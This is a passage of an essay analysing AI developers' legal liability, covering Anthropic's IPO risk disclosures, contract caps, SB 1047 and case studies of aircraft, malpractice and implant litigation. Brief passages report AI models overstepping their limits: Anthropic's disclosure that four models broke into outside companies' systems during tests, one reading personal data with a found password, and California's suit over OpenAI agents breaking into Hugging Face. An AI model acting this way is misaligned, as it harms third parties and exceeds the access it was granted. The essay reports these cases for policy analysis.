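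Readers disagreed about how frank this was. Mills called the warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had said little about risks to anyone but investors. But the document is for shareholders, who lose money only if Anthropic does, so harm that victims can't recover from the company matters much less to them.

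In its most specific disclosures, Anthropic said that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' real systems during security tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator access and read someone's personal information. A plaintiff could use these admissions against Anthropic, so the company had a reason not to make them unless it thought investors needed to know.

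Anthropic acknowledged that a severe incident could expose it to liability, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said it might delay or withhold a model if evaluations showed the model needed more testing. Liability is supposed to produce this kind of change, but Anthropic attributed it to test results rather than the prospect of damages.

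The most useful comparison would be between OpenAI's lobbying and its warnings to investors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports only a confidential filing, which outsiders can't read.

### Contracts and injured outsiders

Developers already limit much of their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms.

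Suppose a hospital pays a developer $2 million a year for an AI system, and the contract caps what the hospital can recover at $2 million. An error by the system costs the hospital $10 million and injures a patient, who loses $5 million. The patient never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit the patient's claim against the developer, but the patient would still have to show that the developer is legally liable. If the patient sues the hospital instead, the hospital might also have to pay the $5 million and still recover no more than $2 million in total. The cap can therefore protect the developer indirectly when victims sue its customers.

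A cap like this is weak evidence that developers expect AI to cause harm, because vendors of ordinary business software use similar terms. The exceptions are more revealing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over death, injury, discrimination or cyberattacks. Sellers reports that Anthropic told investors some of its indemnities have no cap.

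Developers may accept the copyright risk because they chose the training data and customers would not buy without protection. Injuries depend more on how customers use the model, so developers have more reason to leave that risk with customers. Developers may also find injury claims harder to price.

These contracts also help explain the lobbying. A developer can limit its liability to customers in its contracts, but it needs a court or legislature to limit its liability to third parties. We would therefore expect developers to lobby hardest over harm to third parties, even if they expect most claims to come from customers. SB 1047 mainly concerned harm to third parties.

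### What share prices could show

Investors also lose money when they misjudge a law, so share prices could offer another check. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then use the market's return on the day of some news to predict the company's return. If the actual return differs from the prediction by more than ordinary noise, they attribute the difference to the news. No event study of SB 1047 or of the EU directive's withdrawal appears to have been published.

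Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday, so the first trading day to examine would be Monday, September 30, 2024. Suppose investors expected the bill to cost a $2 trillion company $5 billion if it became law, and thought there was a 40 percent chance that Newsom would sign it. The veto should then have raised the company's value by $2 billion, or 0.1 percent. If the stock's daily return normally differs from its predicted return by about 1 percentage point, nobody could detect the effect. For a developer worth $150 billion, the same $2 billion would be 1.3 percent, which is still hard to distinguish from noise on a single day.

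OpenAI and Anthropic had the most at stake relative to their size, but neither had publicly traded shares in 2024. Google and Meta did, though they earned most of their money from advertising. Researchers could study a future bill more easily once Anthropic's shares trade.

The August amendments to SB 1047 would be a more informative event than the veto, because they loosened enforcement before harm but kept damages, whereas the veto removed both. If share prices rose in August but hardly moved after the veto, investors probably minded the early enforcement more than the damages. However, the amendments emerged over weeks of negotiation, so investors may have expected them. A study could not easily isolate the effect of the EU withdrawal, because the Commission announced it on the day of Vance's speech attacking European regulation.

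Even a perfect event study would estimate only a company's stake, not whether the bill would have made the company more careful.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer is still exposed to existing law after a liability bill is defeated. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state did not need SB 1047 to file the suit. A group of state attorneys general had also opened an investigation into OpenAI in June, according to CSIS.

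The suit gives some support to Wiener's claim that developers already faced broad liability, though California may lose. If the court finds that existing law doesn't cover OpenAI's conduct, the ruling will support critics such as Ball, who thought SB 1047 would have added a lot of liability. If California wins, the bill's opponents had less at stake than they claimed.

The industry's main argument against SB 1047 in 2024 was that developers shouldn't have to pay for what other people did with their models. OpenAI can't easily use that argument here, because it was running the agents itself, in its own evaluation. Its customer contracts don't help either, because Hugging Face was not suing as a customer or asking for its fees back.

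It is too early to say whether the suit has deterred anything. OpenAI described its stronger safeguards in August, three months before California sued. It may have added them partly because it feared a lawsuit, but the break-in gave it other reasons.

### Which harms the companies expect to pay for

The evidence differs sharply by type of harm. In the table, "none known" means no developer has publicly reported committing money specifically to that harm.

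| Harm | Money committed | Warnings to investors | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement | Specific, from Anthropic | Developers protect business customers |
| Injury to users, or to people in sexualized images | Possibly part of SpaceX's $530 million reserve | Specific, from SpaceX | Caps limit business customers' claims, but not outsiders' |
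| Break-ins by a developer's own models | None known | Specific, from Anthropic | Caps do not bind the victims |
| Catastrophe | None known | General, from Anthropic | Caps do not bind the victims |

Developers clearly expect to pay for copyright infringement and probably expect to pay for some injuries to users. Both kinds of claim are already in court. It is harder to tell whether they expect to pay for a catastrophe, because accounting rules do not let a company reserve money for an unlikely event, however expensive it would be.

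Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is 262 times SB 1047's $500 million threshold. If Anthropic had a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster large enough to take all of that money, its expected payment would be $131 million a year, but its accounts would show no reserve for it. Anthropic could pay in full for many disasters SB 1047 covered, so it is judgment-proof only against much larger ones.

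A shared fund would be better evidence that frontier developers expect to pay for catastrophes, because they could set up a mutual without waiting for ordinary insurers. Trout thinks they are unlikely to do so unless governments require it, and a developer that is judgment-proof against the largest disasters would have little reason to join. Anthropic has told investors that it might be liable for a catastrophe, but no frontier developer is known to have committed money to paying for one.

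## Whether opposition predicted deterrence in other industries

No study has measured how liability affects frontier developers, but economists have measured what happened when other industries escaped some of it. American aircraft makers, doctors and suppliers of materials for medical implants all faced lawsuits that they or their allies called ruinous, and won legal protection. If strong opposition is a sign that liability makes an industry more careful, safety should have declined once the protection took effect.

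### Small aircraft and the 1994 limit on lawsuits

By 1993 American makers of small private planes were close to extinction, according to *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993), and the most common explanation was the cost and unpredictability of lawsuits. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Injured people could sue a company over any plane it had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying.

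Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994, eight years after reformers began trying to change the law against opponents who worried that some accident victims would go uncompensated. The Act barred product liability claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. It immediately applied to about two-thirds of the fleet. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, resumed soon after it passed. By 1997 Cessna's top lawyer estimated that the company was facing fewer than half as many new lawsuits a year as before the Act.

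To see what happened to safety, Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared how accident risk changed after 1994 for planes over 18 years old and for younger planes, whose manufacturers were still liable. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups, such as better weather forecasts. They also controlled for plane model and the ordinary effects of aging.

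Accidents became less likely when manufacturers stopped being liable. In the main estimate, a plane's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from a baseline of 0.74 percent. The estimate rose to 13.6 percent in the version published in 2012, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's own blog, Marginal Revolution.

Two checks supported the result. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the Act had a drop of almost the same size, although they lost coverage at different times. The researchers also found no effect when they tested 1987 as a false date for the law. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a 15 percent drop, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

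### Why accidents fell when manufacturers stopped paying

An old plane's owner and pilot have the most control over it, and manufacturer liability partly insured them against a crash. Suppose a crash would cost an owner $500,000, and he expects to recover 60 percent of that from the manufacturer. He would bear $200,000 himself, so an inspection that cuts the chance of a crash by one percentage point is worth $2,000 to him. If he can't sue, the same inspection is worth $5,000, so he would pay $3,000 for an inspection he would otherwise skip. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking less care when someone else will cover their losses.

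Pilots did seem to become more cautious. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that night flying in the affected planes fell by about two-thirds and that the share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent. Because nobody records every pilot's precautions, they looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, reasoning that these could happen to anyone. In that group, pilots of planes without coverage were more likely to wear seat belts, file flight plans and have had a recent inspection. The fall in accidents therefore came partly from extra care and partly from less flying.

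Flying probably did not become much less deadly. Helland and Tabarrok first calculated that an 11 percent drop in accidents would mean 58 fewer deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. But when they separated minor accidents from serious ones, they found that only minor accidents had fallen, by nearly 100 percent, which they thought was too large to believe. Pilots already had strong reasons to avoid a fatal crash, regardless of who paid for the plane.

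The study also doesn't show whether liability had made manufacturers more careful. Manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, when they expected to be liable for as long as the planes flew, and they could do little to improve them when the planes turned 18. The study therefore isolates the behavior of owners very well, but its results are consistent with liability having made the designs much safer or having had no effect on them.

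Nelson and Drews blame liability for more accidents. They estimate that liability cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, so pilots kept flying old ones, and that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some people instead built their own planes, which crash more often. These figures depend on liability having caused most of the collapse in sales, but other factors may have contributed.

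The manufacturers' complaint was mostly true. Liability was a large part of why they had stopped making planes, and they resumed production when Congress limited it. Opposition here did accompany a change in what companies released, but not any measured improvement in safety. Pilots' associations also lobbied hard for the Act, even though their members would lose the right to sue, evidently because they cared more about being able to buy new planes.

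### Doctors and caps on damages

American doctors campaigned against malpractice suits during what they and others called crises in the mid-1970s, early 1980s and early 2000s. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association is campaigning again as insurance premiums rise. About 31 percent of doctors have been sued at some point, though more than 70 percent of claims end without a payment.

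Doctors complain that liability leads them to practice defensive medicine, which means ordering needless tests and procedures in case a patient sues, or turning away risky patients. A doctor who practices it is responding to the prospect of damages, so the fourth premise of the argument from lobbying holds, but patients may be no safer.

The protection doctors most often won was a cap on noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than lost pay or medical bills. These damages make up more than half of a typical malpractice award, and by 2015 nearly thirty states capped them.

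*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospital patients suffered more preventable harm after states capped damages. Zabinski and Black compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all introduced caps in the 2000s, with states that did not, according to a review in the online journal Jotwell. They measured harm using a federal health agency's list of mishaps that good care can often prevent, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. If caps led to more of these mishaps, the threat of full damages had been preventing some of them.

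*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found that caps on damages had almost no effect. It used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008 to examine deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, avoidable hospital admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth. The estimates were fairly precise. At one end of the plausible range, leaving damages uncapped would have reduced hospital deaths from the selected conditions by only 2 percent.

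They got a very different result when they looked at what the law required of doctors. Courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors do, and many states once looked only at doctors in the same area. About 16 states switched to a national standard during the period. The quality of care rose substantially where local care had been worse than the national norm and the switch therefore required more of doctors. Quality did not fall where local care had been better, even though the switch allowed doctors there to do less.

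In a 2015 draft, Frakes and Jena compared a cap on damages to a smaller speeding fine, and a new standard of care to a different speed limit. A smaller fine won't change much if most drivers already keep to the limit. Similarly, if the law requires doctors only to do what their colleagues do, most will comply whatever the damages are.

### Why the malpractice studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that Zabinski and Black found more nonfatal mishaps but no increase in deaths, and deaths were one of the main outcomes in Frakes and Jena's study. A sponge left inside a patient, for example, may require a second operation without causing death.

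Timing probably matters too, because caps usually apply only to injuries or lawsuits after a certain date, so doctors feel the difference gradually. After allowing for this delay, Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman found that caps clearly reduced both the number of claims and the size of payouts, according to an abstract that Public Citizen reproduces. A study that treats a cap as fully effective from its first day will tend to understate its effect. Zabinski and Black described a gradual slackening of care, as we would expect if the pressure on doctors also fell gradually.

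But the evidence covers only five states, and something else could have gone wrong in their hospitals during the same years. The trade publisher Relias Media reports that mishaps increased even in areas of care that seldom lead to lawsuits, such as bloodstream infections from catheters. The researchers took this to mean that hospitals had relaxed their standards generally. That is possible, since a hospital that cuts its safety staff will have more mishaps of every kind, but the same pattern would appear if the cause had nothing to do with lawsuits.

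Courts in Illinois and Georgia struck down the caps in 2010, but that was the last year in the researchers' data, according to *New Studies Show* by the campaign group Center for Justice & Democracy. The data therefore can't show whether mishaps then became rarer in those two states. A drop would have made the case against caps much stronger.

Insurance is another reason to expect small effects from caps. Insurers pay most doctors' damages and usually don't charge a doctor more for having a bad record, so a cap saves the individual doctor little money. A cap can still spare doctors the stress and embarrassment of a lawsuit if it discourages people from suing.

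Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms and concluded that caps usually reduced the amount of care without making patients worse off. For example, one study found fewer heart procedures such as bypass operations after caps, but no change in deaths from coronary heart disease. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose member hospitals benefit from caps, paid for the review. The reviewers acknowledge that a study may find no effect only because it was too imprecise to detect one.

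Full damages most likely prevented some hospital mishaps and few deaths, and also led to a good deal of unnecessary treatment. Doctors fought hardest over the size of awards, but in Frakes and Jena's study, award size affected patients less than the standard of care did. This fits the distinction between a company's stake and its marginal incentive.

### Suppliers that left the implant market

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont plastic. The joints began to break apart inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, so patients sued DuPont instead.

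According to Galasso and Luo (2019), *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling plastic for the joints.

In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year. In its letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont blamed "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped selling to makers of permanent implants in 1992, after lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In a survey for the device industry, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers,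 mainly because they feared being sued. Implants brought in so little of their revenue that they lost almost nothing by leaving.

Device makers did much of the public lobbying. At a Senate hearing in 1994, Paul Citron of Medtronic, which makes pacemakers, predicted "inexorable declines in medical device innovation" unless Congress protected suppliers. Broader bills to reform product liability failed in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials and parts for implants as long as they did not help design, test or make the implant and their material was not defective. A supplier that is sued can ask the court to drop it from the case early, before it has spent much on lawyers. Suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and won each time.

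Citron turned out to be right about innovation. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have put inventors off. After 1990, implant patents were 36 percent lower than if they had kept pace with other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Applications to regulators for new implants fell too, perhaps by half. DuPont and other suppliers filed as many patents on the plastics as before. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022), reaches the same conclusions.

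Implant patenting recovered four or five years after the 1998 Act. The recovery is weaker evidence, because device makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering to cover the old ones' legal costs. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost implants would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year to patients, doctors and manufacturers, but they did not fully account for the injuries some of them would have caused.

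DuPont's case is the best real example of the nuisance explanation for opposing liability. Like company C, DuPont faced very expensive lawsuits that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, since its plastic was not defective and it did not design the joints. The suits differed from the textbook nuisance suit in two ways. The patients were badly hurt and could no longer collect from Vitek, so they were not suing just to extract a settlement. DuPont also fought many of the cases. Rosenberg and Shavell thought that a company could discourage weak claims by refusing to settle, but new suits against DuPont rose from 55 in 1990 to 135 in 1994. Perhaps the early verdicts came too slowly to deter other plaintiffs.

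Legal costs alone therefore drove large companies out of a market, even though they kept winning in court. That is deterrence, but nobody has shown that it made implants safer. The suppliers that stayed demanded proof that implant makers had enough insurance and assets. This may have kept out some reckless companies, but the study did not measure it.

Liability does not usually reduce innovation this much. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies which found that liability increased innovation on average. In one, device patents fell in states that had limited doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors who worried less about lawsuits were less interested in buying safer equipment. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that when people sue device makers, those companies and their competitors introduce fewer new products of the same kind. But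 the effect did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not file fewer patents. The damage to implant innovation was unusually wide because one group of suppliers served the whole industry and had no financial reason to stay.

### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In 2010, the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed studies of product liability. Shavell's own model explains how liability is supposed to make companies careful, but according to Frakes and Jena's 2015 draft, the review found no convincing evidence that fear of lawsuits, rather than fear of losing customers, had made products safer. Polinsky and Shavell also estimated that lawyers and administrators cost about a dollar for every dollar that reaches injured people through the tort system. If victims receive $100 million, the system has to prevent about $100 million of harm to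 pay for itself, unless compensation is valuable for other reasons.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who are also law professors, thought it was. They replied that product liability gives injured people a way to hold a manufacturer to account, which has value even if it deters nobody. They also objected that Polinsky and Shavell had treated weak evidence of deterrence as good evidence that there was none.

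The aircraft study supports Goldberg and Zipursky on that last point. Although it is among the most careful studies of product liability, its design leaves out the manufacturers' own choices, where we would expect liability to do the most good. The implant case supports Polinsky and Shavell on cost, since DuPont spent $40 million defending itself and the patients who lost at trial got nothing.

Their argument about customers is less persuasive for AI catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

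### Whether harder lobbying meant a larger effect on safety

There is no common measure of how hard these industries fought, but they all fought hard. Supporters of the aircraft bill took eight years to pass it, supporters of the implant bill kept trying after two filibusters and a veto, and doctors have been campaigning for half a century.

| Industry | Relief it won | How liability had changed conduct | What liability did for safety | Defendant's control over the risk |
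|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | No claims over planes more than 18 years old | Manufacturers stopped making planes | Made owners less careful; effect on design unknown | High at the design stage, low for old planes |
| Doctors | Caps on damages for pain and suffering | Doctors did more procedures | Probably prevented some hospital mishaps, but few deaths | High |
| Implant materials | Protection for suppliers of sound materials | Suppliers left the market | Unknown | Low |

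All three industries fought hard, whether liability had improved safety, made it worse or had an effect that nobody measured, so the strength of the opposition doesn't help much in telling the cases apart. Doctors have campaigned the longest, and the best evidence that liability made people safer comes from medicine, but three cases are too few to draw a conclusion from that. In all three, the industry also won. To learn whether opposition predicts deterrence, we would need to compare them with industries that accepted liability quietly, which researchers have had less reason to study.

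Opposition was a better guide to whether liability was affecting the supply of a product. Aircraft makers and suppliers of implant materials said that lawsuits were driving them out of the market, and they did leave. This makes similar warnings from AI developers more credible. But legislators could check the earlier claims because those companies had left before Congress acted, whereas the opponents of SB 1047 were predicting what the bill would do.

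The last column of the table is more useful for predicting safety. Doctors can respond to the threat of damages by taking more care with the next patient. DuPont could do almost nothing about a badly designed jaw joint except refuse to sell plastic for it.

### How closely frontier AI resembles each case

A frontier developer has a lot of control over its models before release, and it can keep improving their safeguards afterwards if it runs them on its own computers. In this respect it is more like a doctor than like DuPont. It also has less insurance than a doctor relative to what it might owe, so damages should affect it more directly.

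The malpractice studies also suggest that the standard of care matters. Under SB 1047, a court could have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of similar developers. If all of them were equally lax, this standard would have required little of any developer, just as local custom required little of doctors in places with poor care. A developer that had fallen behind the others would have faced more pressure. Frakes and Jena's results give some reason to think that such a developer would catch up and that the more careful ones would not relax.

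Models that anyone can download are more like old aircraft, because the developer no longer controls them and whoever runs them decides how carefully to do so. A business that could not recover its losses from the developer might supervise its AI agents more closely, just as aircraft owners seem to have taken more care with their planes. But this works only when the person who can take precautions is also the person who gets hurt. The public can't protect itself from a biological weapon by being more cautious, so we shouldn't expect a liability shield for catastrophes to have the same benefit as the aircraft law.

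Galasso and Luo suggest that what happened with implants could also happen in AI, because large companies supply a general-purpose product to many startups and the harms are hard to predict. Suppose a startup builds a medical chatbot on a frontier model, the chatbot injures patients, and the startup goes bankrupt. The patients would have the same reason to sue the model's developer that Vitek's patients had to sue DuPont. If enough of them did, the developer might stop serving medical startups, including the careful ones. SB 1047 carried little risk of this, but a law with a private right of action would carry more.

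The comparison with DuPont is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which make most of their money from their models and can't stop offering them as easily as DuPont left the implant market. They can also change how a model answers medical questions, while DuPont had no way to make its plastic unusable in jaw implants. Meta in 2024 is a closer match, because it gave its Llama models away and earned most of its money from advertising. It could have stopped releasing them with little harm to its business, so its warning that liability would lead to fewer open models was more believable than the same warning from a company that depended on selling access to its models.
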